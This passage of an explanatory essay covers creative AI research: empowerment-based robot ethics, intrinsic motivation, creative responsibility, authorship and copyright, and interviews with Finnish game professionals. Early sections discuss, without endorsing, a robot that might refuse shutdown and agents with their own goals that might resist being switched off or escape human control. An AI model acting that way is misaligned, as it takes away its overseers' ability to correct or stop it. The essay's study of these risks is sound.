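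The term that stands in for obedience was slightly higher in a ring around the person, at the distance where she could stop the robot by stepping towards it. A robot that gave this term enough weight would stay where people could switch it off, even though moving away would increase its own empowerment. Salge and Polani don't establish what the weights should be. They reject a strict ranking with human empowerment first, because the robot could nearly always find some tiny improvement to the person's options and would never act on the other two terms.

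They conjecture that a robot that looked far enough ahead would need only the first term, because it would look after itself in case people needed it later. But such a robot might also refuse to shut down because it predicted that the person would have more options with it running.

Salge and Polani say that they are not offering "a complete and sufficient account for ethical robot behavior". The robot would need a good model of what the person can do and sense. If it looked only a short way ahead, it would also miss cases where a restriction now prevents harm later, as environmental laws do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that the measure has no clear connection to people's goals, doesn't account for the limits of their rationality and provides no way to weigh one person's options against another's. For example, someone trying to quit smoking may want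 a robot to hide her cigarettes, but by this measure the robot would help her more by leaving them on the table.

### Surprise and control

The flexibility that makes these agents attractive also makes them hard to test. In their 2016 paper on support and antagonism, Guckelsberger and colleagues warn that the behaviour of agents with bodies and intrinsic motivation is "often surprising, and hard to predict", and they call for experiments in a working system. The companion paper proposes that game developers who need predictability fix the behaviour before release or forbid certain actions. But developers can forbid only the actions they foresee, and the method is valuable largely because it produces unexpected behaviour.

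The 2021 review of embodiment by Guckelsberger and colleagues advises "particular caution when designing for interaction with people", but notes that many kinds of art leave room for playful experiments and that researchers can reset a simulation. The review also counts behaviour "beyond what can be anticipated by the system designer" as an opportunity, because it is a source of novelty. Without any such surprises, there would be much less reason to call the machine creative.

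In April 2026, Franceschelli and Musolesi argued more broadly that the approximate intrinsic motivation programmers already use, such as a reward for exploring, could help AI agents find better solutions. They are much warier of authentic intrinsic motivation, because an agent that really enjoyed its work might choose something useless or far from what people had asked for, "potentially allowing agents to escape human control". They also warn that an agent that set its own goals and wrote its own reward functions might stop being a useful tool. They recommend aiming for machines whose output is new and valuable, which doesn't require motives of this kind.

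This brief argument has no experiment behind it, and it mostly shows that an agent with its own interests could be a bad assistant. A program whose goal is to paint foxes rather than answer email is useless for email, but people can still delete it. They lose control only if it also acts to stop them from deleting it.

On the enactive account, a machine with its own goals would probably resist being switched off, because designers couldn't give it such goals without also giving it an interest in staying on. But if some goals can belong to an agent without serving its survival, as a person's wish to become an illustrator seems to, a machine might have its own goals and still let an engineer switch it off.

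## Who is responsible for what a creative system makes?

When a gallery sells a picture from an image generator, asking who is responsible for it could mean asking who made the creative decisions, who may claim the picture as their own, or who must answer for it if it hurts someone. The answers can differ even when no computer is involved. A photographer's assistant may choose the angle, the photographer may sign the print, and the magazine that publishes it may pay the damages if it defames someone.

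Guckelsberger has written most about creative decisions and a little about claims to the work. His papers on creative autonomy, his 2023 interview and an ethics article he co-wrote contain no developed theory of blame or liability for harm.

### Handing over the decisions

In their 2021 framework, Berns and colleagues define creative responsibility as the ability to make a specific decision in a creative process. They list the decisions that go into an artist's generator and suggest how software could take over each one. Automating a decision gives the system another creative responsibility. The term does not imply blame, so a program can have creative responsibility for choosing colours even though nobody could hold it to account.

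An artist who wants a generator that makes eerie pictures of foxes needs example pictures to train it on. Researchers usually collect as many varied examples as they can, but an artist may use a small personal archive and remove pictures that lead to results she dislikes. Software could instead download pictures and keep the ones that fit the phrase "eerie fox". It could score the fit with CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text.

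She also needs a training objective, or loss function, a formula that scores how far the generator is from doing what its designer wants. The usual objective rewards pictures that resemble the examples. She might add a term that pushes the generator away from the examples, and software could try many such terms automatically.

Then someone has to decide when to stop training. A generator trained only briefly makes crude foxes, which some artists prefer. Software could save copies of the generator during training and pick the one with the best weighted score for image quality, surprise and fit to the phrase. After training, the artist normally looks through many pictures and keeps a few. Software could do this too, by keeping those with the highest scores.

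When a system takes over several decisions at once, it has to search for a combination that works. Five sets of examples, four objectives and ten stopping points give 200 combinations. One training run can cover all ten stopping points, but trying every combination still takes 20 runs. Berns and colleagues warn that a thorough search can use a lot of time and energy, and point out that trying combinations at random is often surprisingly effective.

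The artist has now made none of these decisions, yet the system makes eerie foxes because she wanted them. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that a fully automated system "might still exactly follow user-prescribed goals".

Their own example is Big Sleep, a program Murdock shared online in early 2021. A user types a phrase, and the program searches for a picture that CLIP scores as a good match. For "The Melbourne skyline in pastel colours", it added unrequested pastel strokes to the sky. Users still chose the phrases and picked the best results to post online. The researchers suggest automating both steps, with idea-generating software supplying the phrases. Nobody would then be requesting a particular picture, but a programmer would still have decided what counts as a good idea and a good picture.

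The framework comes closest to giving a system its own goal when it lets the system rewrite its training objective after judging its output. This would give the system "goal-awareness" and make it autonomously creative by criteria that Linkola and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the system needs some standard for preferring one objective to another, and if its designer supplied that standard, the designer's goal still determines which objective the system chooses. Berns and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't let a system act on its own motivations. The system does nothing until someone gives it an input, and a person has already decided whether it will make pictures or music.

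### Can anyone pin creative responsibility down?

Colton and Wiggins included taking on "particular responsibilities" in their definition of computational creativity. Johnson (2014), in *Is it Time for Computational Creativity to Grow Up*, objected that creative responsibility is usually shared among many people and things. We might credit an artist because the work wouldn't exist if she had acted differently, but it also wouldn't exist without her education, her reasons for making it or the materials she used.

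Johnson searched Google Images for the word "secure", restricted the results to certain colours, and asked who would have made the creative decisions if he exhibited the page. He had hardly done anything himself, since Google's software had found the pictures and strangers had supplied them. He proposed that the field drop the word "responsibilities" and study computer systems that contribute to creative behaviour "by playing a role in an interactive system".

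Johnson is right that asking what the work depended on can't single out one creator, but people can still trace many of the decisions behind it. He chose the word and the colours, Google's software selected and ordered the pictures, and he would have chosen to hang the page on a wall. The 2021 framework needs only a list of such decisions.

Such a list would be much less useful for LIES, a music system that is another of his examples. In LIES, sound feeds back through filters while a performer adjusts them. The performer sometimes steers the sound, sometimes reacts to it, and often can't tell what a change will do. It would be hard to divide that performance into separate decisions and say who made each one.

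Johnson also discusses the composer John Cage, who wrote a piece by copying star charts onto music paper and treating the stars as notes. Cage gave up choosing the notes, but he chose to take them from star charts. Similarly, an artist who lets software make every decision about her foxes has chosen to delegate those decisions.

### Who may claim the work?

In 2017 Guckelsberger and colleagues doubted that creative systems "fully own their artefacts, as they cannot justify why they originated them". This brief remark reflects their view that such systems don't own their goals, and isn't about copyright. It would be too strict as a general rule, because a four-year-old's drawing is hers even if she can't justify making it.

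In *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings consider who contributed to a work. They discuss *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, which Christie's sold in October 2018 for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. A Paris collective called Obvious made it with a neural network, relying largely on code by a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat. His open-source licence allowed them to use the code, but he received neither credit nor money.

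McCormack and his co-authors conclude that the artist, the developer of the algorithm and possibly the people whose work trained it share authorship of such a picture. They think people may increasingly accept algorithms as partial authors, but that crediting the humans accurately matters more for now.

The 2017 remark would rule out the neural network as the portrait's owner, but it wouldn't help divide the credit between Obvious and Barrat. The 2019 account at least implies that Barrat deserved some, but offers no way to work out how much. Dividing credit is even harder for a generator that learned from millions of pictures, since a viewer would learn very little from a list of everyone who made them.

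A program can also be named as an author without having legal rights to the work. The same 2019 paper mentions that in 1984 the US Copyright Office listed a program called Racter as the author of a book, but not as the claimant of its copyright. One argument for withholding the rights is that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and computers don't need that incentive.

In his 2023 interview with Aalto University, Guckelsberger called for "quick and transparent legislation" on whether and how artists would get credit and pay when their work was used to train a model, and on who would own the copyright in what the model produced. He also wanted professional artists to help regulate and develop these systems, because he thought debates on social media and in the news were often too superficial to guide policy.

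In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts doesn't by itself make someone the author of the output, though they may have a claim to what they add or to how they select and arrange the material. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. The artist who handed over every decision might therefore have no copyright in a single fox picture, but she could have some in a book of fox pictures that she selected and arranged.

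The law is less settled on whether artists must be paid when their work is used for training. In June 2025 a federal district judge held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, which requires no permission or payment, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. In the EU, a 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine data from works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder opts out. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training material. Neither EU law guarantees that artists get paid.

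### What game professionals thought

Before the US court rulings and the AI Act, working artists already had to decide what to do. For *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (2023), Vimpari, Kultima and colleagues, including Guckelsberger, interviewed 14 professionals from 12 Finnish game studios about text-to-image generators. The 11 men and three women included artists, art directors, designers and a chief executive, and had worked in the industry for a median of 12 years. The researchers recruited half of them through social media and half through their own networks.

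Each interview lasted about an hour and took place in November or December 2022. Two researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts. They began with topics from 22 press articles and revised their labels as they read, a method called template analysis. They ended up with more than 300 labels, which they grouped into 12 themes.

Most participants thought the generators fundamentally changed their role, for example from making pictures to directing a machine that made them. Almost all saw the generator as a tool and not as a creative partner. Several also saw it as a possible competitor for their jobs. A narrative designer worried about becoming "the assistant to the AI", who would fix hands with too many fingers, but a team lead thought artists would be "super happy" to paint over generated pictures.

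Two participants in senior roles estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work on a finished piece. That figure doesn't show whether a person is directing or assisting. Someone could do the remaining 10–20% by choosing the idea and rejecting bad versions, or by redrawing fingers in a picture that her boss had generated. Choosing the idea would give her much more creative responsibility, even if redrawing the fingers took longer.

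More than half of the participants raised ethical concerns, mostly about copyright. Many were uneasy about software that had learned from fellow artists' work without those artists being adequately paid, and almost as many held back because nobody knew who owned the output. More than half kept generated pictures separate from the final product for legal or ethical reasons. One lead artist used AI only to find a starting point because he thought going further would take work from people who had spent years on their craft.

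More than half nonetheless used artists' names in prompts. One art director considered this unethical, so he described the brush strokes and lighting he wanted. This let him make more of the creative decisions, but it did nothing for the artists whose pictures were used to train the generator to produce brush strokes.

They also disagreed about hiring. One art director expected a studio to need two or three concept artists instead of five, but the chief executive said she would always pay a human over a machine. Vimpari and colleagues were unsure whether employers would keep choosing humans under commercial pressure. They urged policymakers to reform copyright and to consider that automation might take away work that people find meaningful.

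Interviews with 14 people can show what sorts of worries exist, but not how common they are. All 14 had already tried the generators, and in late 2022 most were only exploring them for future work. Ternar, Denisova and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Game Development*, report that at least 7% of games on the online store Steam disclosed some AI-made content, up from 1% a year earlier. Their review of ten interview studies and similar research gave the Finnish study its top quality rating, but Guckelsberger and Kultima co-wrote both papers.

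### Who answers for harm?

If the fox generator produced a picture that defamed a real person, a list of who made each decision would help an investigator but wouldn't settle who should pay. The software may have chosen the picture, but it has no money and nothing to lose. The artist shouldn't escape blame just because she let the software choose. Her responsibility would depend partly on what she could have foreseen and whether she checked the picture before publishing it.

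Guckelsberger comes closest to this question in *Ethics is not a 15-minute box-ticking exercise*, an article about developers' duties written with Snell, Floréen and others. They argue that developers must think about ethical problems throughout the life of a system, and that an outside ethics expert can't do this for them because she usually knows too little about the project. They also criticise checklists, which may encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking.

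This division of labour is sensible, but it covers only what developers should do beforehand, not who is to blame if a developer thinks carefully and someone gets hurt anyway. According to the article, the AI Act requires some organisations to assess how high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement and recruitment, affect people's fundamental rights. A generator of fox pictures would probably not count as high-risk, so much would depend on the developer's conscience.

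### AI that doesn't learn from human art

At the end of the 2023 interview, Guckelsberger suggested that people ask "what kind of creative AI is best for us" instead of whether AI can be creative. He is now exploring one possible answer in a project that runs from September 2025 to August 2029. Aalto University's *Autotelic Creative Artificial Intelligence* describes the project's aims but doesn't yet list any findings. An autotelic activity is one that someone chooses and pursues for its own sake.

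The project is motivated by the concern that AI which imitates human creativity "may flatten our creative expression, motivation and skill development". People who can get a passable picture in seconds might stop learning to draw, and their pictures might look alike. The Finnish interviews give this only limited support. A few participants feared that people would lose interest in learning traditional skills, but most were excited that people without those skills could now make pictures.

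The proposed alternative is AI that would be creative differently from people and wouldn't use human work as examples of creativity. Guckelsberger described some of the thinking behind this in a 2025 talk at a workshop on intrinsically motivated learning. According to the abstract in IMOL's *Christian Guckelsberger* (2025), he argued that creativity and intrinsically motivated learning are "deeply intertwined", and proposed studying the connection through conceptual analysis, formal theories and simulations.

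A system that didn't imitate people might give them ideas they wouldn't have had otherwise, much as birdsong has inspired composers. It might also make things that nobody sees any value in, which is the problem of embodiment distance again, so the project could fail even if its engineering succeeded.

Artists will guide the project by making work about good and bad futures with such AI, and the public will be able to respond at exhibitions. Guckelsberger lists a €1.145 million grant from the Research Council of Finland that includes money for commissioned work and exhibitions. Visitors could react to a working system before companies sell anything like it. But people who visit exhibitions about AI don't represent the public as a whole, and the project's short summary doesn't cover how their reactions would change the research.

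Such AI would ease the dispute over training data if it really learned without human art, because there would be no painters to credit or pay for examples. But if the developers used CLIP to pick the best pictures, the system would still depend on human work, since CLIP learned from pictures and captions that people made.

Ownership of the output would become harder to establish. Under the US rule, a picture that a machine made for its own reasons would probably have no copyright owner. That might suit a public exhibition, but a game studio would be reluctant to build a product around pictures that any competitor could copy.

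Responsibility for harm would also be harder to assign. When an ordinary generator makes an offensive picture, investigators can look at the prompt and the training data. An autotelic system might have had no prompt and might have developed its goals over months of contact with thousands of visitors. Its designers could honestly say they hadn't foreseen the picture.

They would still have decided to build a system whose behaviour they couldn't foresee, and a gallery would have decided to show it. Before the exhibition opened, they and the gallery could agree on who would watch the system, who could switch it off and who would pay for any damage.
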